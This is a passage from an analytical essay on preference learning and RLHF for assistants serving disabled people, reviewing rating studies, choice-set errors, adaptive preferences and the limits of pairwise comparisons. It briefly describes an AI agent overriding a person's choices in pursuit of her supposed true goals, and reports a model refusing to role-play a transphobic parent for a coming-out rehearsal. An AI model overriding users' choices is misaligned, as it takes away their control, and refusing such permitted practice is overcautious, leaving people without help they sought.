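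If outsiders and insiders differ only in how they use the rating scale, preference learning can largely avoid the problem by having annotators choose between two answers instead of scoring them. Comparisons would not fix the errors of focusing on losses and failing to foresee adaptation, because both can change which answer looks better. For example, an annotator who pictures only the first week after an amputation may prefer an answer full of sympathy to one that explains how to get a parking permit.

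### How disabled and non-disabled people rate ableist comments

Studies of ableist speech, meaning speech that demeans disabled people, come closer to what annotators do. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha collected 200 comments from social media and from published accounts by disabled people, and classed 175 of them as ableist. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI models to rate how toxic and how ableist the comments were, on a ten-point scale. The average ableism ratings were:

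| Raters | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point lower than disabled people did, a statistically significant difference, but the two groups rated the other comments almost the same. The gap between ratings of the two kinds of comment was 3.9 points for non-disabled people and 4.9 for disabled people. On average, both groups would probably prefer the same answer if one was clearly ableist and the other was not, though non-disabled people would be less sure. The averages are of little use for predicting harder choices between two comments that both sound friendly.

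The models' toxicity ratings of openly hostile comments did not differ significantly from those of disabled people, but three of the four models rated veiled comments as less toxic than disabled people did. One comment praised a blind person's fashion sense as amazing for someone who can't see. Disabled raters gave it 8.4 for toxicity, and Gemini gave it 2.6. Claude made the opposite mistake with a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism, rating it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. An assistant trained on Claude's ratings might learn to avoid disabled people's own objections to insults.

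A model's average rating can be a poor guide to how it would rank answers. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two raters put items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Of the four models, Gemini gave ableist comments the lowest average toxicity rating, the furthest from disabled people's average, but its ranking agreed best with theirs, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4's average was closer, but its ranking agreed least, at 0.36. This gives developers some reason to choose Gemini for comparing answers, but not for flagging comments above a fixed threshold.

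Disabled people also differ among themselves. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, had 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rate 100 of these comments, some translated into Hindi for the Indian participants. Indian participants rated the ableist comments higher for ableism, 6.97 against 6.47, and the other comments much higher, 2.43 against 1.12. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.55 for ableism and 0.51 for toxicity. Since only three to five people rated each comment, chance must have lowered these correlations somewhat, but they are weak evidence for a single standpoint shared by disabled people.

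Drawing on participants' explanations, Phutane and Vashistha describe Indian participants as more tolerant of ableist comments, more attentive to the speaker's intention, and keen to educate the person who made the remark. Oddly, this more tolerant group also gave the higher harm ratings. Perhaps people can find a remark more harmful and still be more willing to forgive it. If so, harm ratings alone would be a misleading guide to how an assistant should reply.

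Models are also unstable proxies. In the first study, Gemini Flash rated ableist comments 1.7 points lower than disabled Americans did. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated them almost three points higher. The comments, scales and prompts differed, but correcting the second model for the first one's leniency would have made its ratings worse. All eight models in the second study also rated comments more leniently in Hindi than in English. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models need to be tested.

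### Language models that speak as group members

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used 3,200 human participants to test how well four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answer as members of a group. The 16 identities tested included people with impaired vision. For each identity, they collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating a member, then measured which set the models' answers resembled more.

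When asked what it is like to have impaired vision in America, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. On political questions, the same was true in 27 of 48. The comparisons apply six measures to the same answers, so they are far from independent, but the pattern appeared in all four models. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it brought up being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, which a person with impaired vision who has opinions about immigration is unlikely to mention first.

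Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Online text seldom records who wrote it, and when it names a group, the writer is often an outsider. This also explains why the models imitated White people badly in 23 of 24 comparisons on the first question. White Americans seldom mention being White, so text that identifies people as White often comes from others. The explanation seems plausible, and it has little to do with whether a group is disadvantaged.

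The models also gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible answer categories. Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Prompting with a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", often brought the answers closer to those of group members. This method doesn't work for blindness, because a name doesn't indicate whether someone is blind.

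Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal when models labelled toxic messages or rephrased something positively, and they consider models acceptable for some labelling that would cost too much by hand. But they ran these tasks only for race and gender, so the result doesn't cover disability. Their group of people with impaired vision also included people who are colour-blind, most of whom know little more than anyone else about using a screen reader. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as developers train models to produce likely continuations of online text, but results from 2023 models can't show whether that holds for today's.

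### When outsiders judge well

Proxies judge better when people who live with the condition have told them what to look for. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) considers it unsafe and impractical to collect a large set of preferences about scene descriptions entirely from blind people in real time. The researchers first studied which descriptions blind and low-vision users preferred, then turned the findings into guidelines that sighted annotators followed to build the full dataset. The blind users checked the requests for descriptions but did not write them, so a need that none of the writers thought of would have been hard to add later.

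*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) uses real questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their photographs. The models described each photograph without seeing the question asked about it. Researchers who could see the question then judged, over 92 test cases, whether each description answered it and which of two descriptions they preferred. If someone has asked what flavour a tin of soup is, a sighted judge can tell which description names the flavour without any insight into blindness. But when neither description answered the question, the researchers used their own rules, such as preferring specific terms to vague ones. The people who had asked the questions did not choose between the descriptions, so the test doesn't measure how often they would have disagreed with the researchers.

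People without a condition can sometimes judge things that people with it can't. For *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 blind and low-vision people watched videos twice, once with descriptions by human novices and once with descriptions from an AI system, and rated both for clarity, accuracy, objectivity and detail. The results favoured the AI system, and 28 participants mentioned its clarity, which they were well placed to judge. But six of them were completely blind and could judge accuracy only from the sound and from whether the description made sense. They might have rated a fluent description of the wrong event highly, while a sighted person would have noticed the error.

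Asking people close to those who live with a condition does not replace asking those who live with it. Wang and colleagues point out that relatives and carers of autistic people may press for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves ask for accommodation and less stigma. Carers have often observed the condition for years, but their preferences may still reflect their own worries.

The council could divide the work accordingly. Residents who need step-free access would say what a good answer must contain, including details a planner might miss, such as whether the lift works on Sundays. Any careful annotator could then check whether a route has forty steps. This won't work for the tenant who wants to stay near her sister, because there are no other insiders to write guidelines for her.

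## What do choices reveal when people's options are limited?

Outsiders may misjudge what residents who need step-free access would want, so the council could look at what those residents do. A wheelchair user's trips are evidence of her preferences that doesn't rely on an annotator's guess. But a choice only shows which option she preferred among those she had, and travel records seldom list the other options.

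### The ramp and the stairs

Suppose a wheelchair user crosses the railway twice a day. The stairs would take four minutes and the ramp takes twelve, and she always takes the ramp. The council wants a program to learn from trips like hers how much residents mind longer trips, so that its assistant can weigh a quick route against a pleasant one.

Let each minute of travel lower a route's score by $w$. Someone with a positive $w$ dislikes long trips, and someone with a negative $w$ enjoys them. Extended to any number of options, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that she takes route $c$:

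$$P(c \mid w, C) = \frac{e^{-w\,t(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{-w\,t(c')}}$$

Here $t(c)$ is the length of the route in minutes, and $C$ is the choice set, meaning all the routes that the program assumes she could have taken. If the program assumes that both routes were open to her, then

$$P(\text{ramp}) = \frac{e^{-12w}}{e^{-12w} + e^{-4w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{8w}}$$

A resident who mildly dislikes travelling ($w = 0.1$) would take the ramp 31% of the time, and one who mildly enjoys it ($w = -0.1$) would take it 69% of the time. Each ramp trip therefore favours the second description by a factor of about 2.2. After ten trips, or one working week, the factor is nearly 3,000. The program infers that she likes long journeys, and the assistant may start sending her on longer routes.

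If the program knows that only the ramp was open, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{ramp}) = \frac{e^{-12w}}{e^{-12w}} = 1$$

whatever the value of $w$. Ten trips or ten thousand would teach it nothing about how she values her time, which is the correct conclusion.

Now add a second step-free route that takes twenty minutes. She still takes the twelve-minute ramp, and this time she has turned down a longer trip that she could have made. What the program learns from the same behaviour depends entirely on the choice set:

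| Routes the program assumes were open | Probability of the 12-minute ramp | What the program infers |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs (4 min), ramp (12 min) | $1/(1+e^{8w})$ | She likes longer trips |
| Ramp only | $1$ | Nothing about time |
| Ramp, long ramp (20 min) | $1/(1+e^{-8w})$ | She dislikes longer trips |
| All three | $1/(1+e^{8w}+e^{-8w})$ | She doesn't care about time |

The program could also be designed to learn a dislike of stairs. If stairs lower a route's score by $s$, the probability of the ramp becomes $1/(1+e^{8w-s})$, and her trips now fit a woman who values her time and strongly dislikes stairs. That would improve most of the advice she gets, but the program would still treat her inability to climb stairs as a dislike that saving enough time could outweigh. With $w = 0.1$ and $s = 2$, the assistant would recommend the stairs whenever avoiding them added more than twenty minutes.

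The barriers that restrict her most leave the least evidence, because they prevent trips entirely. Suppose the only clinic that treats her condition has steps at the entrance and she has never gone there. The formula needs an observed choice, so the clinic adds nothing to what the program learns. If the developers count every day she stayed at home as a decision not to go, the program will infer that she has little interest in the clinic.

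### Errors about the choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Only inattention limited her options, and a resident who has never heard of the new lift is in much the same position.

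The researchers tested such errors in simulated grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, and a simulated robot inferred the person's goals while assuming the person had a different set. They measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse it did than it would have with the right set. They sorted the errors by whether the robot's set was too small, too large or only partly overlapped the person's, and by whether the best path had been open to the person.

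Median regret was zero in all five resulting classes, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. The researchers also proved that expected regret is zero under certain symmetry conditions. But mean regret varied widely between classes. When the best path was closed to the person, mean regret was 0.23 if the robot's set was simply too large and 2.06 if the sets only partly overlapped, with a worst case of almost 25. In those partly overlapping cases, the person sometimes chose the worst path in the robot's set, which led the robot to conclude the opposite of the truth.

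Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, but this is poor advice for the wheelchair user at the railway. The program's set contains everything she can do and also the stairs, and errors of this kind are milder on average. But as the researchers note, the program's set is guaranteed to include an option worse than the one chosen only if the person had at least two options. She had one, so the program can get her preference backwards, as it did in the first row of the table. The advice is safer for people with several options.

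The experiments used toy grids and mostly random choice sets, so their figures don't indicate how large the problem would be in a city. They also concern inferences from behaviour, whereas RLHF typically asks annotators to compare answers. RLHF largely avoids this error because the developer knows which two answers the annotator saw. The error returns whenever developers treat what people do as a sign of what they want.

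### Telling goals from mistakes

Even with the right choice set, the program has to assume something about how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a goal and a planner. The planner turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

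A neighbour who can climb stairs might still take the ramp every day. She may enjoy the walk and choose it for that reason. She may have no goal and follow a fixed routine. Or she may hate the walk and reliably choose what she hates. All three explanations predict exactly the same trips, so we can't tell which is true, however many trips we observe.

Scientists usually break this kind of tie by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together. By that measure, the perverse account is barely longer than the sensible one, since it only reverses the goal and the planner. The account with no goal is among the shortest of all. A realistic account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this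 makes it longer than the absurd ones. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it.

People infer goals from behaviour all day, and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A program needs such assumptions too, and somebody has to supply them. The assumption that hardly anyone enjoys delay is reasonable for most commuters, but assumptions like this are more likely to be wrong for people whose lives the programmers know little about.

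This problem also makes it harder to say what belongs in the choice set. A man with chronic fatigue can climb the stairs, but doing so leaves him in bed the next day. The program could treat the stairs as closed to him, as open but exhausting, or as a good route that he avoids out of excessive caution. His trips are consistent with all three, but each leads to different advice.

### Should an assistant follow revealed preferences?

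Gabriel sees advantages in learning from behaviour. The evidence is accessible, economists have studied the approach closely, and learning this way could help a system respond in real time and avoid doing things that nobody wants. But he points out that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people face. An assistant might learn a great deal about residents' daily commutes but nothing about what a wheelchair user would want in a fire, when the lifts stop working.

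More fundamentally, he objects that it's unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. Ignorance, addiction and a habit of heavily discounting the future lead people to choose things that harm them. People also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. A resident might prefer a street with no wheelchair users, and an assistant could learn to satisfy that preference even though it deserves no weight.

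The third problem Gabriel raises is that people with few opportunities may come to want less. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. If so, the wheelchair user's records could be misleading even about what she wants, because she may have stopped wanting to go to places she can't reach.

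### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it. Almost everyone's preferences are adaptive in this loose sense, so the difficulty is in saying which are unreliable. The philosopher Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), a philosophy paper on disability and justice, accounts like Elster's locate the fault in how the preference formed. The fox's preference counts as adaptive because he fools himself without noticing. It would not count if he had deliberately cultivated a taste for fruit he could reach.

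Martha Nussbaum rejects this test because people often adjust their desires unconsciously and are better for it, as when an adult stops longing to be the world's best opera singer. She looks instead at what a person prefers, and considers a preference suspect if it is for something one should not prefer, such as going without one of the central capabilities, the opportunities she thinks every good life needs. She discusses videos that encouraged Indian women to see more options for themselves, and argues that nobody would call the videos progress if they had taught the women to hide indoors all day, however much the women had thought about it.

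Another philosopher, Serene Khader, wants to criticise such preferences without calling the people who hold them irrational. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change after examining it and living in better conditions.

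Khader also describes mistakes that outsiders make when they look for such preferences. They assume that someone making the best of a bad situation is doing what she wants overall. They overlook trade-offs that circumstances impose, so a woman who risks HIV to avoid angering the husband she depends on seems to them not to care about her health. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Someone reading housing records could easily make the second mistake. A tenant who moves to the edge of the city for a working lift has not shown that she values lifts above her friends, because she could not have both.

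The reviewer asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when the choice is rational and only the conditions need to change. That seems a fair question about the woman on the ramp, because nothing is wrong with her preferences and calling them "adaptive" would suggest that something is.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, has a more serious complaint about the label. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, she argues that Nussbaum's approach counts physical health and bodily integrity among the basic goods, and so treats physical disability as the lack of at least one of them. A disabled life can then never be as good as a similar life without the disability. If a disabled woman says she prefers her life as it is, anyone applying the approach has to dismiss this as coping because of what she says, without any evidence that she has deceived herself. The approach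 also risks being circular, since people with reliable preferences are supposed to help draw up the list of central goods, but only people who value the goods on the list count as reliable.

The 2015 paper answers that Barnes and the theorists she criticises use "adaptive" in two senses. A preference is well-being adaptive if it formed irrationally and is a poor guide to the person's interests. It is justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what society owes her, even if it is perfectly rational. The paper takes its example from Sen. In 1944, after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of Indian widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although the widows were more often malnourished. A widow who fed her children first may have judged her own interests well, but her contentment was no reason to give the widowers priority for health care.

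The book chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice* draws the same distinction and classes both kinds as lacking autonomy, but only the first as irrational. Khader denies that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy, so she would reject the claim that both kinds lack it.

Neither way of handling these preferences is neutral. Suppose the council takes them at face value. Few wheelchair users travel by tram because the stop has no lift, so planners see little demand for a lift and don't build one. The next year's records show little demand again for the same reason.

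If the assistant discounts what disabled residents seem to want, it will probably substitute other people's idea of a good life, even though many disabled people rate their own lives far better than outsiders expect. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger, which is that an agent trying to satisfy a person's true goals can gain by its own measure from overriding her choices if it believes she pursues those goals badly. A resident who asks for a quiet route to the park might get repeated suggestions that she see a rehabilitation specialist.

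The two senses of "adaptive" suggest a reasonable compromise. The assistant should normally follow a resident's preference when advising her about today's trip, but the council should not treat her contentment as a reason to build fewer lifts when it decides where to put them. These two uses of her preferences can't be fully separated, because an assistant that only ever suggests her usual routes may never mention that the tram stop now has a lift.

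### Does the body have preferences of its own?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that developers should also align AI systems with the body's goals, which people's choices and statements leave out. The body's mechanisms for fighting infections and suppressing tumours, which mostly work without the brain detecting it, have goals, he says, in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a house warm. Developers would have to learn about these goals from biology, medicine and perhaps sensors.

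Miller's main example is a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash but can influence who gets hurt and how. As a professor, he would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands. A dancer might give more weight to her knees, ankles and spine, and a parent to the baby in the back seat. If an elderly passenger has recently had a hip replaced, the car should try to spare that leg. A general preference for surviving is too vague to guide any of these decisions.

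The example is convincing, but it supports a weaker claim than Miller's. The dancer knows she cares about her knees and could tell the car so, but she can't tell it how much force they will withstand. The car needs that fact about her body to act on a value she already holds. A system can therefore need detailed medical knowledge without treating her knees as having preferences of their own.

A biological function also isn't automatically a value. Fever helps the body fight infection, but a patient who takes medicine to lower a mild fever isn't wronging her immune system. Armstrong and Mindermann deny that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, and they describe their result as an instance of Hume's point that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be. Miller needs a further reason to count a bodily mechanism's target as something that matters. The usual reason is that a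 failing body causes suffering or ends a life that the person values, but that reason rests on the person's experience and interests.

Miller's cases of conflict support the same conclusion. He asks whether an assistant should act on an anorexic teenager's statement that she must not eat or on signs that her heart is in danger. Most people would choose to protect her heart. But he also allows that a dying patient in severe pain may reasonably want her wish to stop treatment to take priority over her body's drive to survive. Bodily goals favour survival in both cases, so something else must explain why the answers differ.

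His argument is strongest for people who can't express a preference, such as infants or patients in a coma. They make no choices that a program could learn from, so bodily signs may be the best available evidence of what is good for them. Even then, a nurse who responds to falling blood pressure acts for the patient's sake, not for the sake of the blood pressure.

### Repairs, and what each one needs

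Defenders of learning from behaviour can accept much of this and try to fix the method. The most direct fix is to have the program estimate which options each person had as well as what she wants. Suppose its prior is that one resident in a hundred can't use the stairs, another one in a hundred mildly enjoys long trips ($w = -0.1$), and everyone else mildly dislikes them ($w = 0.1$). After ten ramp trips and no others, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 97.5% that this resident can't use the stairs. Someone who only mildly enjoyed long trips would probably have taken the stairs at least once.

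That is an impressive result for a week of data, but it depends on the starting beliefs. If the one in a hundred enjoyed long trips ten times as much ($w = -1$), she would almost never take the stairs either, and the program would end up close to fifty-fifty. So the repair needs the sort of assumption about human goals that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. Better information about barriers, including slopes, broken lifts and residents' health, would help, though many people won't want to give the council medical details. For the man with chronic fatigue, "open" or "closed" is also too crude a description of the stairs.

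Another approach is to vary the options. A wheelchair user's choice between a twelve-minute and a twenty-minute ramp shows how she values her time, as does her behaviour before and after a new lift opens. This requires at least two feasible routes that differ in a relevant way. More variety helps to separate goals that happen to lead to the same route in one situation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't separate goals from mistakes. Varying the routes also can't produce evidence about the clinic until she has a way in. A portable ramp at the entrance for a few months would give the council its first data on whether she wants to go, although she may need longer than that to change her habits if she has arranged her life around not going.

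Varying the options also partly tests for adaptive preferences. If residents start using the tram as soon as it has a lift, their earlier absence was a poor guide to what they wanted. If they don't, they may never have cared for trams, may not have heard about the lift, or may not trust it to work on the way home. The test also can't be used when nobody can remove the limit on people's options.

The council could also ask people what they would choose if the barriers were gone. This costs little and covers trips that have never happened. But someone has to know which barriers to ask about, and residents have to imagine a life they may never have had, just as people without disabilities struggled to imagine living with one. A resident whose hopes have shrunk may say that she wouldn't go anywhere new. The council could try to correct for this by asking what she would want if she were fully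 informed, but Gabriel notes that any such correction goes beyond what anyone can observe, and that well-informed people can still want harmful things. Khader proposes working out the correction with the people concerned. That seems the fairest method, but it takes far more time than reading travel records.

People can more easily say which options they had than what they would do in a different city. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person when her behaviour looks implausible, though they left the idea for future work. A wheelchair user can say whether she could have taken the stairs without having to imagine anything, and her answer would be enough to stop the program from inferring that she likes long journeys.

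## What can a comparison between two answers not express?

With a rating screen, the council knows exactly which two answers a resident saw, which avoids the main problem with travel records. But even if the council has also recruited residents who need step-free access, and they rate the assistant's advice themselves, much of what they know may not reach the assistant, because a click on one of two answers gives little information about the person who clicked.

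### What one click records

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share $p$ of annotators picks the first answer, each choice carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is never more than one. For the footbridge, which three annotators in four preferred, it comes to 0.81. A full ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, even though it yields 36 pairs. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, so a comment of forty words might hold two hundred. Much of a comment may be irrelevant, of course, and developers can collect clicks by the hundred thousand. The more serious problem is that some kinds of information never enter the clicks at all.

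According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, a comparison doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer, how strongly she preferred it, whether she was choosing for herself or for everyone, or what she would have asked for if she hadn't been shown these two answers.

The gap between scores that the Bradley-Terry model computes from people's choices reflects only how consistently they choose, so it can't show how strong a preference is. A resident who always prefers "six minutes" to "a short walk" is as consistent as a wheelchair user who always picks the route without stairs, so the model gives both preferences the same gap. Developers can recover the difference by adding comparisons that involve trade-offs. The first resident would accept vague wording to get a quicker route, while the wheelchair user won't take the stairs even to save an hour. This works well if somebody thinks to include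 those pairs.

The confusion between personal and public preferences is easier to fix. Someone who climbs stairs without trouble may want the footbridge for herself and still think the assistant should recommend the ramp to anyone who hasn't mentioned their mobility. She can express only one of these opinions when she chooses an answer, but the council can tell her which one to give.

A comparison cannot express a preference for an answer that nobody offered. If both routes include stairs, choosing between them cannot teach the reward model that a third route without stairs would be far better. Only the gap between the two scores counts, so two excellent answers look the same as two useless ones with the same gap. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that annotators had marked as incomparable, which also discarded any complaint behind the mark.

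### The annotator's situation

Arzberger and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how a comparison omits the circumstances behind a choice. A crowdworker asks a language model for advice on dealing with stress. One answer offers practical coping strategies and the other offers sympathy and encouragement. She is acutely stressed at the time and wants comfort, so she picks the sympathetic answer. The developers see only the click and treat it as a preference for sympathy in all situations. The model then learns to comfort people who want practical help.

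This argument comes from a perspective paper without an experiment, so it shows how an error could arise but not how often it does. The paper also overstates the error a little. A reward model takes the request into account, so it would apply her preference mainly to requests like hers, and one stressed crowdworker has little effect among hundreds of calm ones. The error becomes systematic when annotators and users are in different situations, for example when contractors at their desks imagine being stressed while users write in the middle of a panic. An assistant could ask whether someone wants comfort or advice, but annotators can reward that question only if one of the two answers includes it.

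Arzberger and colleagues also criticize the annotation task more broadly, because it collects only a single measure of how good an answer is and doesn't help annotators work out what they value, which people often find hard to put into words. Quality checks can add to the problem. Many annotation projects catch careless workers with "honeypot" questions, whose answers the developers already know. That is sensible for questions of fact, but if the developers' answer is the footbridge, a wheelchair user who picks the ramp will look careless.

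### Words that describe and evaluate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is too thin a concept to represent what people value, because it only orders two options. The same ordering could mean that a person tends to choose one option, likes it more, or judges it better overall. People reason with thick concepts, such as health, beauty or humour, which describe a thing and evaluate it at once.

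"Undignified" is a thick concept too. Suppose a wheelchair user rejects a route into the town hall that goes past the bins and through the goods entrance. She finds it undignified to come in with the deliveries when everyone else uses the front door. From her choice alone, a reward model might learn that residents dislike bins. The assistant could then send her to a clean side door where she has to ring a bell and wait for a porter, which she would find just as undignified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main worry about thinness is that, without people's reasons, developers can't predict what those people would endorse when the options are new.

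Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that concepts like dignity are seldom simple features of an option, in response to the suggestion that dignity can raise or lower the score as distance does. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it.

A better reply is that reward models for assistants usually start out as language models, which have already processed many uses of "undignified". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. If so, her click only has to indicate which concept she had in mind, not teach it. A single click fits many concepts, but one typed word beside it would rule out most of them. It would still matter whose usage the model had learned, since outsiders write much of the text about disability.

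### Values without a common scale

Using a single score also means assuming that any two options can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them both, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a preferential gap.

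A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. Suppose a tenant can't decide between a flat near her sister and a flat across the city with a working lift. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly lower rent for the second should make her choose it. If it doesn't, she has a gap in her preferences. A rating screen still forces her to pick one. If she picks each half the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the flats equal scores. If the lower rent then adds 0.5 to the second flat's score, the model predicts that she will choose it 62% of the time, even though she is as undecided as before.

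Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work that found people do have such gaps, and they suggest other ways to represent preferences. One is to give each option a range instead of a number, and to infer a preference only when one range lies entirely above the other. If the flat near her sister ranges from 4 to 9 and the flat with the lift from 5 to 8, the ranges still overlap after adding 0.5 to the second, so no preference is inferred. Another way is to keep a separate score for each value. They accept that a single number has the advantage of being compact, and that any practical replacement would need to be compact too.

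Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose describing a decision in three stages. The tenant first evaluates each flat separately for rent, access and closeness to her sister. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally she decides. A comparison records only the decision. A program could in principle infer the earlier stages from her decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not contain enough information.

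The harm from lacking a common scale depends on what the assistant is used for. RLHF scores the text of an answer, not the flats it describes, so an answer that sets out what the tenant would gain and lose in each flat can score higher than one that picks a flat for her, even if the flats have no common measure. The objection is much stronger when the assistant signs the lease or removes flats from the list before she sees it.

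Many reward functions add up points moment by moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that these functions can't easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. If the tenant promised her sister in August that she would stay through the winter, a description of the flats in November wouldn't include that promise.

### Experiences without shared words

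Sometimes people can't state their reasons because the words don't exist. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes people who cannot understand an important part of their lives, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. She calls this hermeneutical injustice when the concepts are missing because people like them had little part in shaping the common language. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at an American university in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. Wood could give only personal reasons when she claimed unemployment benefits, and she didn't get them. Women who met to discuss her case found they had similar stories and settled on the name "sexual harassment".

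Other philosophers, including Gaile Pohlhaus, have replied that marginalised people often do have the words, but that other people fail to learn them. Many people with chronic illnesses count their energy in "spoons", and a man with chronic fatigue can tell a friend that crossing the footbridge takes three. An annotator who has never heard the expression might mark an answer as nonsense for using it.

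Comparisons have an advantage here because people can make them without words. The man can pick the route with a bench halfway even if he could never explain how the bench helps him, much as people can pick the better of a robot's two attempts at scrambling an egg without defining success. But a person or a model has to write the answers he compares, and an experience that nobody has put into words is unlikely to appear in either. Asking him for written reasons would not help with that, and would favour people who already know how to describe their needs.

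### What people write about how AI should behave

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined the 1,500 PRISM participants' short descriptions of how AI should behave to see what people ask for when they can answer in their own words.

One researcher read all the answers and labelled 400 of them freely to see what they contained. The researchers then tried having a language model build a list of categories, but the categories grew vague or redundant as it read more answers. Instead, they used ValueCompass, an existing list based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, adding two categories and changing three. For each value, a human coder marked each answer as requesting it, rejecting it or mixed. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed moderately (kappa of 0.49). They differed most over categories such as helpfulness and customisation,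 which each coder interpreted consistently but in her own way. Written answers therefore contain more information than clicks, but readers have to interpret them and don't always agree.

These are some of the results:

| Value | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Human likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Social order (here, limits on what AI may say) | 106 | 18 | 38 |
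| Influencing users, including bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |
| Health | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sense of belonging | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested (49%), but they meant different things by it. Most wanted answers to be factual or accurate. Some wanted to hear every side of a question so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group relied on methods such as peer review. A few wanted to hear unpopular claims they thought political correctness suppressed. An assistant that always follows the experts would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

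Some participants' answers came from particular circumstances. One participant wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and complained that a language model refused to play the parent. If a rating screen had shown two polite refusals, the participant could not have expressed that complaint by choosing one of them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations for errors. Twelve of the models' responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one mistake. In two cases, the participant picked the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate a limit, since people can't reward accuracy they can't check.

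The researchers conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture preferences as varied as these. That is plausible, but they analysed what people wrote and did not train a reward model to see what it missed. They also argue that comparisons can't capture conditions, such as a participant's wish that AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to. But comparisons can capture this condition if annotators judge answers both to requests that ask the AI to sound human and to requests that don't, because the reward model's input includes the request.

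A value's low place in the table doesn't show that people don't care about it. Participants were describing a chatbot, and few people think of their health when describing one. They answered quickly, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that such answers depend on what people have recently seen in the news or experienced with AI. People also tend not to request what they already get or take for granted. Someone who has organised her life around a heart condition could easily use her forty words to say that a chatbot shouldn't make up facts.

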